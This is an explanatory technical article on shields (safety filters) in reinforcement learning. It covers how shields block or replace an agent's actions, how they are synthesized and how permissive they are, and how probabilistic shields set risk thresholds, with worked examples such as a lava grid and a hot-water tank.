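# Permissiveness, task reward and learning when a shield overrides a reinforcement-learning agent

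## How a shield fits into reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. Each time the agent acts, the environment changes and returns a number, the reward. Over many repetitions, the agent shifts towards the actions that led to more reward. Trial and error is a problem when some errors would wreck a robot or injure a bystander. A shield is a runtime component that lets only actions it classifies as safe reach the environment. Control engineers usually call it a safety filter. The shield operates both during and after training, so the agent often learns from experience in which the shield has restricted or changed the agent's actions.

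### The learning problem

For example, a wheeled robot can move north, east, south or west on a grid of square cells. Its charger is fifteen cells east of its starting cell, in the same row, and a strip of lava runs along the row's southern edge. The robot earns 1 for plugging in, on the step after it reaches the charger, and −1 for driving into the lava. Every other step earns 0. An attempt, or episode, ends when the robot plugs in or touches the lava.

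Researchers write such a problem as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states $s$ (here the cells), a set of actions $a$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. On a dry floor, the action "east" always moves the robot one cell east. On a wet floor, it might do so with probability 0.9 and slide the robot into the lava with probability 0.1.

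A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for choosing: the probability of each action in each state. The agent's aim is a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of all future rewards, each shrunk according to how far off it is:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works out the case of $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth $0.99^{15} = 0.86$ now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. The robot's two sensible routes on a dry floor have these lengths. It can drive straight along the lava in 15 moves, or go up one row, across and down again in 17.

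The action value, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. If the robot behaves optimally afterwards, then in the starting cell $Q$ is 0.86 for east, 0.84 for north and −1 for south. The robot does not know these numbers at first. Q-learning estimates them by nudging the old value, after every step, towards what the robot has just observed:

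$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose the robot's current estimates are 1 for the charger cell and 0 for moving east from the cell just before it, and $\eta = 0.5$. One move east raises the second estimate to $0.5 \times 0.99 = 0.495$. Later visits carry the value back along the row, cell by cell.

Policy-gradient methods skip the table of values and adjust the policy itself. The policy has parameters $\theta$, in practice the weights of a neural network, and each update moves them in the direction that makes well-rewarded actions more probable:

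$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(G_t - V(s_t))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The term $V(s_t)$ estimates the expected return from state $s_t$. A second learned function, the critic, computes this estimate, and the policy is then called the actor. If the critic's estimate for the starting cell is 0.50 and the robot drives east and collects a return of 0.86, the difference of +0.36 makes "east" more likely next time. Policy gradients also suit robots with continuous actions, such as speed or torque, because they don't require searching for the action with the highest $Q$.

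Reinforcement learning works only if the agent sometimes tries actions that do not look best, which is called exploration. A common rule, ε-greedy, picks a uniformly random action with probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. With ε = 0.1 and four possible moves, the robot drives south by chance in 2.5 per cent of its steps. Over fifteen steps beside the lava, it has a 32 per cent chance ($1 - 0.975^{15}$) of driving in, even if it has already learned where the lava is.

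The difference between on-policy and off-policy methods matters a good deal when a shield is used. On-policy methods, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), update a policy using actions that the same policy has just chosen. Off-policy methods can learn from actions chosen in any way, including, as Murphy notes, human demonstrations. Q-learning and soft actor-critic, a popular method for continuous control, are both off-policy. When a shield replaces the robot's action with another, the resulting experience comes from an action the robot's policy did not choose, and on-policy methods are not designed to learn from such experience.

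### Before the agent or after it

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds an idea from the control of reactive systems (programs that respond continuously to inputs) to this loop in two ways. A preemptive shield acts before the agent chooses, giving it a list of safe actions to choose from at every step. Beside the lava, the robot receives "north, east, west" and cannot choose south. A post-posed shield acts after the agent chooses, so if the robot chooses south, the shield sends another move to the wheels instead.

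In the post-posed arrangement there are two actions to keep apart. The proposed action is the one the agent's policy chose, and the executed action is the one the environment received. When they differ, an override has taken place. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, use the current names, pre-shield and post-shield, and define them as functions. A pre-shield maps a state to a set of permitted actions. A post-shield maps a state and a proposed action to one executed action:

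$$\sigma_{post}(s,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \text{ is safe in } s \\ f(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The user supplies the fallback function $f$. It can return a fixed action (such as braking), the least risky action available, or the safe action that the agent assigns the highest $Q$-value.

The safe action set in a state contains the actions after which safety can still be maintained from then on. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff must slow down while it can still stop before the edge. The shield's designers compute the safe action set, or part of it, from a model of the environment. They also ask for what they call minimum interference: the shield should forbid an action only if it could endanger safety. A shield's permissiveness is how close it comes to this goal, meaning how many of the truly safe actions it allows.

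Whether a pre-shield or a post-shield is better depends partly on the software. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, that PPO and deep Q-learning have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes a pre-shield easy to attach. Without such a version, attaching one can be hard. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that has already been trained, because it overwrites the chosen action. However, they say that overwriting may slow exploration and may disrupt the association between an action and its reward.

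For the post-posed case, Alshiekh and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the agent submits a ranking of several actions and the shield executes the first safe one. If the robot ranks south first and east second, but south is unsafe, it goes east. The shield picks its own action only when every action on the list is unsafe.

### Replacement, projection and masking

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts existing methods into three categories by how they handle an unsafe action, and these categories have become convenient terms for describing them.

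In action replacement, the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one that need not resemble it, such as a random safe action or one chosen by a fallback controller. For example, if the robot proposes moving south and that is unsafe, the shield might send it north.

Action projection replaces an unsafe proposed action with the closest safe one. This requires a measure of distance between actions, so it suits continuous controls better than a choice among four directions. If the robot sets its own speed and the fastest safe speed near the lava is 0.4 metres per second, the shield reduces a proposed speed of 0.9 to 0.4.

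Action masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, so no override is needed. If moving south is unsafe, the robot can choose only from the remaining actions, and it executes its choice unchanged.

Replacement and projection are thus the work of a post-shield, and masking is the work of a pre-shield.

### Penalties and budgets

Blocking actions at runtime is one approach to safe reinforcement learning. Könighofer and colleagues list two others: shaping the reward to penalize unsafe actions, and adding a separate cost function whose expected total must stay under a limit. Both influence which actions the agent learns to prefer, but neither blocks an action once the agent has chosen it.

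The robot example shows how a penalty can fail even when learning succeeds. Suppose the floor is slightly wet, so that the straight route ends in the lava once in 200 attempts. With a penalty of 1, left undiscounted for simplicity, the straight route is worth about $0.995 \times 0.860 - 0.005 = 0.851$, and the detour is worth 0.843. The optimal policy therefore takes the straight route and occasionally ends in the lava. A penalty of 10 would make the detour the better route, but somebody has to find that number, and the agent still drives into the lava until it has learned from the penalty.

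With a limit on expected cost, the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty for unsafe behavior. The agent maximizes return subject to, say, an average of at most 0.01 falls per episode. A robot that falls once in 200 attempts satisfies that limit, but nothing prevents that one fall. During training, the robot may fall far more often than the limit allows before its policy settles. Krasowski and colleagues call both penalties and limits of this kind soft constraints. They count it as an advantage that neither requires an explicit model of the environment, since the agent learns about danger by experience. Soft constraints may be the better choice where unsafe actions do no major damage.

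Experiments support the difference, with some exceptions. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents on a slippery grid with lava, with a reward of 1 at the goal, −1 in the lava and a slip probability of 0.1. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Agents whose shields allowed a small fixed risk fell in only a few times and earned a high reward early. In a second grid, a patrolling adversary tried to catch the agent, and being caught also carried a penalty of 1. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary, and the number of times it was caught rose steadily.

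An obvious alternative to a shield is a larger penalty for unsafe actions, which Alshiekh and colleagues tested. Their robot had to visit coloured regions of a 9-by-9 grid in order, without hitting walls or staying too long on a bomb. The unshielded robot trained with large penalties failed to reach the top reward, which both the shielded robot and an ordinary unshielded one attained. In a delivery-drone simulation in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, however, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded one, though it took far longer and crashed while learning. All of these experiments use small grid worlds built by researchers who develop shields, so they help explain how shielding works but are weaker evidence of its value elsewhere.

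### A guarantee relative to a model

A shield uses a model to decide what is safe, so its guarantee is limited by what the model covers. A key point in Könighofer and colleagues' overview is that a shield cannot prevent harm caused by something the model fails to capture. For example, a robot whose map omits a lava cell can drive into that cell even when its shield is working correctly. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a more realistic example. A shield can ensure that the system never enters a state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly.

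The model can leave out everything irrelevant to safety, such as where the charger is. But Krasowski and colleagues require it to be conformant, meaning that it covers every safety-relevant behaviour the real system can show, allowing for disturbances and the designer's own uncertainty. A coarse model can meet this requirement by assuming the worst, but it then rules out some safe actions. The correctness proof in Alshiekh and colleagues likewise holds only for environments that conform to the model. Simulated grid worlds meet this condition easily. The toolkit of Pranger and Könighofer generates the shield's model from the simulated world itself, so the two agree by construction, but nobody can generate a model of a real warehouse floor this way.

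### What the agent loses and what it learns

Suppose the model is right and the shield never lets anything unsafe through. A fixed shield and its environment together form a new Markov decision process, as Alshiekh and colleagues observe, so an algorithm that converges on Markov decision processes in general will also converge on this one if it can observe any state the shield keeps. But the best policy in the new process may be worse than the best in the old one. For example, suppose the robot's floor is dry, but the shield's model allows for a slide into the lava on any eastward move along the bottom row. The shield forbids those moves, so the robot has to take the detour, and its best possible return drops from 0.86 to 0.84. The loss is small on this grid, but it could be much larger on a map where the forbidden row is the only way to the charger.

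A shield can also disrupt learning, even where it forbids nothing the agent needs. If the robot proposes south and the shield executes north instead, the robot moves one cell north and receives a reward of 0. It could record that outcome under "south", under "north", or under "south" with a penalty, and it would learn something different in each case. Alshiekh and colleagues compared several post-posed shields in a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent. Only the robot that ranked three actions and received no penalty for overridden proposals found the optimal path. Robots that proposed a single action, or received a penalty, settled on a worse one.

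For any shield, we can ask how much reward the agent loses because the shield forbids some safe actions, and how the agent's learning changes when the environment receives a different action from the one the agent proposed.

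## Why some shields forbid more than others

Two shields that protect the same robot from the same accident can forbid different actions because their designers gave them different models of what might happen. Alshiekh and colleagues describe how to compute a shield from a written safety rule and a rough model of the environment, and prove that the shield forbids no more than it must, given that model. Their running example, a hot-water tank, is small enough to work through by hand.

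### From a safety rule to a shield

The tank holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second. The agent controls an inflow valve, which lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second when open and nothing when closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The agent's task is to save heating energy, but the shield does not take energy use into account.

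The designers first write the safety rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. In this notation, $G$ means "at every step" and $X$ means "at the next step":

$$
\begin{aligned}
&G(level > 0)\;\land\;G(level < 100)\\
&\land\;G\big((open \land X\,close) \rightarrow XX\,close \land XXX\,close\big)\\
&\land\;G\big((close \land X\,open) \rightarrow XX\,open \land XXX\,open\big)
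\end{aligned}
$$

The second line means that if the valve is open now and closed one second later, it stays closed for the two seconds after that. The third line is the same rule for opening.

Standard algorithms translate such a rule into a safety automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads one observation and one action per second and enters an error state when something breaks the rule. For the tank, the automaton must track the valve's setting and how long it has lasted. The designers then add another automaton, the abstraction, which describes how the water level can change without assigning probabilities to the changes. Each second, the level can stay the same, rise by up to 2 litres if the valve is open, or fall by up to 1 litre if it is closed.

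Pairing the states of the two automata produces a game, which has 602 states for the tank. An environment player picks the next observation, and a system player responds with an action. The system player loses if the safety rule is broken. It wins immediately if the environment player makes a move that the abstraction rules out, because the shield only has to work where the abstraction holds.

The next step is to find the winning region, the states from which the system player can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment player does. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains the standard method, which works backwards from the set of unsafe states. The algorithm adds every state in which the environment player can answer each possible action with a move into that set, and it repeats this until there is nothing left to add. The running time is proportional to the size of the game.

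In the tank, a level above 99 litres counts as unsafe. If the valve has to stay open for one more second, any level above 97 is already lost, because 2 litres might flow in and none out. If it has to stay open for two more seconds, any level above 95 is lost, and for three seconds, any level above 93. The highest level at which the agent may open the valve is therefore

$$99 - 3 \times 2 = 93.$$

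A similar calculation applies to the tank's lower limit. The tank can lose 3 litres while the valve stays closed, so the agent may close the valve only when the tank holds at least 4 litres.

The shield allows every action that is certain to stay in the winning region $W$. If $g$ is the current state of the game, $l$ the latest observation and $\delta$ the function that gives the next state, the list of allowed actions is

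$$\lambda(g,l) = \{a \mid \delta(g,l,a) \in W\}.$$

This list contains only "close" when the level is 94 and the valve is closed. But if the valve has been open for three seconds, the agent may keep it open at any level up to 97, because it can still close the valve one second later.

### Minimal compared with what?

The tank's owner might complain that the shield will not open the valve at level 94, even though the tank has never come close to overflowing. Alshiekh and colleagues answer such complaints with a proof that every action the shield forbids had to be forbidden.

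The proof constructs a different environment with the same actions, in which every next state the abstraction allows is equally likely. Any finite sequence of events that the abstraction allows therefore has some chance of happening. The shield forbids an action only if the environment player could respond by forcing a violation, and a violation of a safety rule always happens after finitely many steps. So in the constructed environment, the forbidden action carries a non-zero probability of a violation, no matter what the agent does later. At level 94, for example, there might be three seconds of full inflow with no outflow. The tank's history so far is consistent with the real tank behaving like the constructed one, so a shield that allowed the action could not guarantee safety in every environment that fits the abstraction.

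The proof covers all environments that fit the abstraction, though the agent works in only one of them. "Minimal" is therefore relative to the abstraction. If the owner's pump never delivers more than 1.5 litres per second, opening the valve is safe up to 94.5 litres, and the shield forbids some safe actions. If the designers had assumed an inflow of up to 3 litres per second, the limit would be 90. Both shields are minimally interfering, each for its own abstraction. If the abstraction allows the water to jump from any level to any other, the winning region is empty and no action is certain to be safe, so even a minimal shield is useless.

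Krasowski and colleagues express the same point as a chain of sets. For a state $s$, let $A$ be the set of all actions, $A_s(s)$ the safe action set, and $A_\varphi(s)$ the verified action set, which contains the actions that the shield's model can prove safe. Then

$$A_\varphi(s) \subseteq A_s(s) \subseteq A.$$

The actions in $A$ but outside $A_s(s)$ are dangerous, and any sound shield must forbid them. The actions in $A_s(s)$ but outside $A_\varphi(s)$ are safe, but the shield forbids them because it cannot verify that they are. For example, suppose the tank is at level 92, the valve has been closed for a while, and the pump can deliver at most 2 litres per second. Opening the valve and keeping it closed are both safe, but a shield designed for up to 3 litres per second can verify only keeping it closed.

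### Sources of over-restriction

One reason a shield forbids safe actions is that the game treats chance as an opponent. In a delivery-drone example in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, wind sometimes pushes the drone diagonally. The game ignores the probabilities and lets the environment player choose the direction of each push. One cell near a building then counts as dangerous because the environment player can push the drone into the building whether it flies north or east, however rare such a gust is. The paper acknowledges that this may be overly conservative. Designers who know the probabilities can instead allow a small risk.

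Assuming the worst case is more reasonable when there is a real opponent. Pranger and Könighofer count this as a benefit in their grid with a pursuing adversary, because the shield handles avoiding capture and the agent only has to learn its task.

Wide bounds on disturbances also make a shield forbid more. A shield has to cover every inflow its designers consider possible, so a designer who has not measured the pump will choose a generous upper bound. If the assumed maximum is $q$ litres per second, the shield allows the valve to open only at levels up to $99 - 3q$ litres. The table shows how this limit falls as $q$ rises. In this example, the real pump never exceeds 2 litres per second, so opening is safe at every whole-litre level from 1 to 93.

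| Assumed maximum inflow (litres per second) | Highest level at which the valve may open | Share of truly safe levels at which the shield allows opening |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93 | 100% |
| 3 | 90 | 97% |
| 5 | 84 | 90% |
| 10 | 69 | 74% |

The loss here is gradual, but it can also be sudden. The open valve lets in at least 1 litre per second, exactly the largest outflow in the original model. If the designers raised the assumed maximum outflow to 1.1 litres per second, the environment player could drain the tank even with the valve open, and the winning region would contain no states at any water level.

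How far ahead a shield predicts also affects how much it forbids. Some shields predict the next few steps while the agent is running, instead of computing a winning region in advance. In one scheme that Krasowski and colleagues describe, the shield accepts an action if it can be followed by a sequence of actions that stays safe and ends in a terminal set, which contains states the designers already know to be safe. For example, a car might be able to slow down by 2 metres per second every second, with "standing still" as the terminal set. If the shield predicts only two seconds beyond the proposed action, it cannot verify any speed above 4 metres per second, even on an empty road a kilometre long. With four seconds, it can verify speeds up to 8 metres per second.

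A short look-ahead makes a shield too strict if the look-ahead must end in a terminal set, but can make it too lax otherwise. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested a shield that checks only whether the agent can probably stay safe for a given number of steps. In one simulation, the agent chooses between a safe road and a risky but more rewarding one, then follows it for 100 steps. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the final policy had a 40.1 per cent chance of an unsafe episode. At 100 steps or more, the chance was zero. In a simulation with a gravity well, the chance of an unsafe episode fell from 47.1 per cent with a look-ahead of 6 steps to 1.5 per cent with 200. The look-ahead made little difference to safety in the other three environments.

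### Boxes, grids and convex sets

A tank has one water level, but a robot's state may consist of many continuous numbers, and its safe set can have a complicated shape. Designers usually approximate this shape with simpler ones that fit inside it, so the shield also forbids the safe states that the simpler shapes leave out.

The most common approximation is a grid of rectangular cells. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, give an example in which it fails completely. A point circles the centre of a square that is 4 units wide and has a disc-shaped obstacle in the middle. The point stays the same distance from the centre, so it never hits the disc if it starts outside it. A grid divides the square into 16 cells, each 1 unit wide. A cell counts as unsafe if it touches the disc, or if any point in it could move to an unsafe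 cell in the next time step.

If the disc has a radius of 0.5, only the four central cells touch it. But a point at (1.1, 0.1), just outside these cells, moves in one step to about (0.49, −0.99). It is still safe, 1.1 units from the centre, but it is now in a central cell, so the algorithm marks its original cell unsafe too. Repeating this step for the other cells marks all 16 as unsafe, although the disc covers only about 5 per cent of the square.

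Their solution is to change the coordinates. If the grid uses angle and distance from the centre, the point's distance never changes, so no safe cell leads to an unsafe one. In their case studies, a suitable choice of coordinates often reduced the number of cells by several orders of magnitude. But someone has to find those coordinates, and the researchers relied on knowledge of the system in two of the three cases and on a heuristic in the third.

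A finer grid would also help, but halving the width of the cells doubles their number along every dimension, so a six-dimensional grid would have 64 times as many. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents a tool that computes the most permissive shield for a given rectangular grid. "Most permissive" has the same limitation here as "minimal" does for the tank, because no shield on that grid allows more, but a shield on a finer grid might.

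A single box also fits poorly inside a round set. The largest square inside a circle covers 64 per cent of its area, the largest cube inside a sphere fills 37 per cent of its volume, and in six dimensions the figure is only 6 per cent. Convex sets, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points, are more flexible than boxes but cannot have gaps. Suppose a car can avoid a pillar by steering between 10 and 30 degrees to the left or between 10 and 30 degrees to the right. A convex set containing both ranges would also contain "straight ahead", so the shield can allow only one range and forbids half of the safe actions.

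Designers often accept such losses because the most permissive shield takes too much computation to build. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024) reports this for safety rules that involve numbers as well as true-or-false statements. The most permissive shield requires the complete set of valid responses to the environment, and designers usually use an incomplete set. In one of the paper's examples, a shield built without one of the valid options replaces a proposed output of 2 with −1, although 2 was safe.

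### Measuring permissiveness

The most direct measure is the share of safe actions that the shield allows:

$$\frac{|A_\varphi(s)|}{|A_s(s)|}$$

The designers can average this over states. For continuous actions, they can compare lengths or volumes instead of counting. The last column of the tank table is one such measure. But this kind of measure requires the true safe action set, which the designers could use as the shield if they had it. In practice, that set is only available for small test problems with known dynamics.

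Two shields can also be compared without knowing the true set. One is more permissive if, in every state, it allows every action that the other allows, and it also allows some that the other doesn't. This doesn't always produce a single best shield, especially if the safety rule allows some risk. Suppose an episode may carry a total risk of 10 per cent, and the agent can take two shortcuts, each with a risk of 6 per cent. A shield can allow either shortcut but not both, since together they carry a risk of nearly 12 per cent. Neither resulting shield is more permissive than the other. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) introduces saturated permissiveness, a variant of maximal permissiveness, for this situation. A problem generally has many saturated shields. All of them allow more than a shield that assumes the worst possible policy, and they give the same guarantee.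 The paper also shows how to extend a safe shield step by step while the agent is running, so that it approaches saturation, although this can require storing very many combinations of past events and actions.

Another measure is the size of the safe set, the number or volume of states from which the shield can guarantee safety. In the circling-point example, this is zero for the rectangular grid, although about 95 per cent of the square is actually safe. The measure is easy to compute and does not depend on the agent, but it gives every state the same weight, so a shield could cover 99 per cent of a warehouse and still exclude the doorway that the robot needs.

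Experimenters can measure the intervention rate most easily, because they only need to log the proposed and executed actions. Over $T$ time steps, it is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[a_t^{\text{executed}} \neq a_t^{\text{proposed}}\right],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the actions differ and 0 if they don't. But this rate depends on the agent as well as the shield. As *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes, an agent that never proposes an unsafe action behaves as if there were no shield.

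The intervention rate can be misleading, because a shield that forbids more does not always intervene more often. In the tank example, one shield assumes an inflow of at most 2 litres per second, and a stricter one assumes at most 5. An agent that keeps the water between 40 and 60 litres has an intervention rate of zero under both. The rates are also equal for an agent that always proposes opening the valve, if the real inflow is 2 litres per second and the outflow is 1. The level then rises by 1 litre per second when the valve is open and falls by 1 when it is closed. Under the first shield, the water moves between 93 and 98 litres, and the shield overrides the agent for 5 seconds out of every 10. Under the stricter shield, the water moves between 84 and 95 litres, and the shield overrides the agent for 11 seconds out of every 22. The intervention rate is 50 per cent in both cases.

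A low intervention rate may therefore mean that the shield is permissive or that the agent is cautious. Experimenters would at least have to use the same agent to compare shields by this measure, and even then they might miss a difference. With action masking, the agent never proposes a forbidden action, so the rate is zero however strict the mask is.

### Enlarging the verified set with data

If a shield is strict because its designers were uncertain, measurements should allow them to relax it. Krasowski and colleagues cite several works from 2016 to 2018 in which the safe set starts small and grows as the agent gains experience. Recent work has applied the same idea to shields that the designers recompute during training.

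The method of Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues requires designers to know which states can follow each action, but not how likely each one is. While the agent acts, the method counts the outcomes and calculates an interval for each probability. Suppose the data put an action's risk between 10 and 30 per cent, and the limit is 20 per cent. A robust shield blocks the action because it uses the worst value in the interval, while an optimistic shield uses the best value and allows it. As the data accumulate, the interval narrows, and the robust shield may begin to allow the action too.

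This can take a lot of data. One way to calculate the intervals uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. If an action has led to an accident in a fraction $\hat p$ of $n$ attempts, the upper end of the interval is

$$\hat p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the interval is wrong. With $\hat p = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the upper end is 34 per cent after 100 attempts and 21 per cent after 1,000. It takes about 1,520 attempts to fall to 20 per cent, and about 228 of them end in an accident. In the experiments, the robust shield that used this type of interval sometimes never became precise enough. A different estimator, which has no such statistical guarantee, needed less data, and the researchers made it their default.

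A strict shield can also prevent the agent from collecting the data that would relax it. If the shield blocks an action because it has never been tried, the agent can't try it, and the shield keeps blocking it even if it is safe. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues found that this happened in practice. They let the agent ignore the shield in 5 per cent of steps and explore by choosing at random from all actions, including the forbidden ones. This gives up some protection during training in return for a more permissive shield later.

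They tested the method in five simulated environments, with 100 runs of each configuration. At first, every action seemed too risky, so the default shield mostly had to fall back on the least dangerous ones. After one or two updates, it found sufficiently safe actions most of the time in four of the environments. The exception was an aircraft simulation, where the agent had to learn how another plane moved. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many safety violations as a shield given the true probabilities. But the adaptive shield allowed less. In a grid where the agent had to walk around a predator, it kept the agent to a few narrow paths, while the shield with the true probabilities let it move more freely.

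Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, estimate a safe set for continuous states. They look for a set in which the agent can remain for $N$ steps with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$. They assume that the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, with unknown weights. After estimating the weights from data, they allow an action $u$ in state $x$ if a cautious estimate of the probability of staying safe is high enough:

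$$\underbrace{\hat\theta^{\top}\phi(x,u)}_{\text{estimate}} - \underbrace{\beta\,\sigma(x,u)}_{\text{scarce data}} - \underbrace{d L_\phi \delta_x}_{\text{grid}} \;\geq\; 1-\epsilon$$

The second term is large where there are few data. The third allows for the error from using a grid, and depends on the number of features, $d$; how sharply they can change, $L_\phi$; and the grid spacing, $\delta_x$. For example, suppose the required probability is 0.95, the estimate is 0.99, and the deductions are 0.05 for scarce data and 0.01 for the grid. The result is 0.93, so the shield forbids the action. If further data reduce the first deduction to 0.02, the result is 0.96, and the shield allows it. More data would not reduce the deduction for the grid; that would require a finer grid or a tighter bound on the features.

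A search through noisy data for a larger set may select one that looks safe only by chance. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use one batch of data to propose a larger set and a separate batch to check it. The shield adopts the new set only if it passes the check. The data for checking must come from independent runs under a fixed policy, and each new proposal needs a fresh batch.

The experiment used a version of MountainCar, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car had to stay within limits on its position and speed. With deep Q-learning, 9 of 30 training runs avoided violations without the shield, and all 30 did with it. The figures were the same with SARSA, an on-policy relative of Q-learning. These results support the shield's safety, but they don't measure how much the verified set grew. The experiment also used a hand-tuned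 setting for the data term instead of the theoretical confidence level, so it tested a practical version of the method, not its formal guarantee.

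## Choosing how much risk a probabilistic shield accepts

A shield that accepts no risk is of little use when every move carries some risk. Suppose the floor beside the lava is slightly wet, and each move along the bottom row has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sliding the robot into the lava. A zero-risk shield forbids all these moves, so the robot can only stand still. If the robot can also slide while standing, the shield forbids every action.

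Experiments in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* show how restrictive a zero-risk shield can be. On a 5-by-3 grid with slippery cells and a pit, the shield allowed only 2 per cent of the actions that a purely reward-seeking agent proposed. In a drone-delivery grid, it allowed 21 per cent.

A probabilistic shield allows an action if its risk is below a limit. Its designers have to choose that limit and decide how to measure an action's risk, which also depends on the actions that follow.

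### The risk of a single action

The usual measure is the lowest probability of a later violation that the agent can still achieve after taking the action. Call it $\rho(s,a)$, and let $v(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability from state $s$. Then $v(s)=1$ if $s$ is unsafe, and otherwise

$$\rho(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'), \qquad v(s)=\min_a \rho(s,a).$$

An algorithm can start with $v=0$ in every safe state and apply these equations repeatedly until the values settle.

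For example, suppose that moving east along the lava slides the robot into it with probability 0.1, while moving north always takes the robot out of danger and so has a risk of 0. East has a risk of $0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0=0.1$, because a robot that survives the move can still go north from the next cell. In a walled corridor where the robot has to keep moving east along the lava, the lowest achievable risk is 0.1 with one move left, 0.19 with two and 0.271 with three.

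The measure assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible after the action in question. A reward-seeking agent usually won't.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

The simplest rule sets an absolute threshold, such as 0.05, and allows every action whose risk does not exceed it. If three actions have risks of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.2, the shield allows the first two. In Pranger and Könighofer's lava grid, the threshold determines how far from the lava the shield keeps the agent.

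An absolute threshold fails in a state where every action is dangerous. If the risks are 0.12, 0.2 and 0.5, a limit of 0.05 permits nothing, yet the agent has to do something. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows action $a$ if

$$\delta\cdot\rho(s,a)\le \min_{a'}\rho(s,a').$$

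With $\delta=1$, only the safest actions pass, and with $\delta=0$, all of them do. Raising $\delta$ makes the shield stricter, unlike raising an absolute threshold, which makes it more lenient. With $\delta=0.5$, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. In the first state above, the shield again allows the actions with risks 0.01 and 0.02. In the second, it allows those with risks 0.12 and 0.2. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has a move, and the shield doesn't change the lowest achievable risk in any state.

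However, if the safest action has no risk, the ratio rule forbids every action that has any, unless $\delta$ is exactly 0. The relative shield is then as strict as a zero-risk one. This was the case in all the benchmarks of *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, where some policy could always avoid danger completely. Its experiments therefore also included a version that limits the difference in risk instead of the ratio.

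Brorholt and colleagues combine the two approaches with a rule from *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their shield applies an absolute threshold when at least one action meets it. Otherwise, it allows the safest action and any others within a small margin of it. The table shows all four rules applied to three states.

| Rule | Risks 0.01, 0.02, 0.2 | Risks 0.12, 0.2, 0.5 | Risks 0, 0.001, 0.3 |
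|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit of 0.05 | allows 0.01, 0.02 | allows nothing | allows 0, 0.001 |
| At most twice the lowest risk | allows 0.01, 0.02 | allows 0.12, 0.2 | allows 0 |
| At most 0.04 above the lowest risk | allows 0.01, 0.02 | allows 0.12 | allows 0, 0.001 |
| Absolute limit of 0.05, with a fallback margin of 0.01 | allows 0.01, 0.02 | allows 0.12 | allows 0, 0.001 |

The ratio rule is most lenient in the dangerous state and strictest in the almost harmless one, which is the reverse of what most designers would want.

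Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game PAC-MAN and on service robots in a warehouse. To estimate the probabilities in the shield's model, they watched the adversaries in small arenas and counted how often each one moved in each direction, given the agent's approximate position. The model left out rewards, such as which items the agent had already collected, because these don't affect safety. This made it at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than a full model. The shielded agents committed fewer safety violations and performed better than unshielded ones. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020), a later conference version of the work, the shielded agents also needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes to learn. But the rule limits the risk of each action separately, and later work showed that this does not limit the risk of a whole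 episode.

### How small risks accumulate

If each step carries an independent 1 per cent risk, the chance of at least one accident in 100 steps is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63.$$

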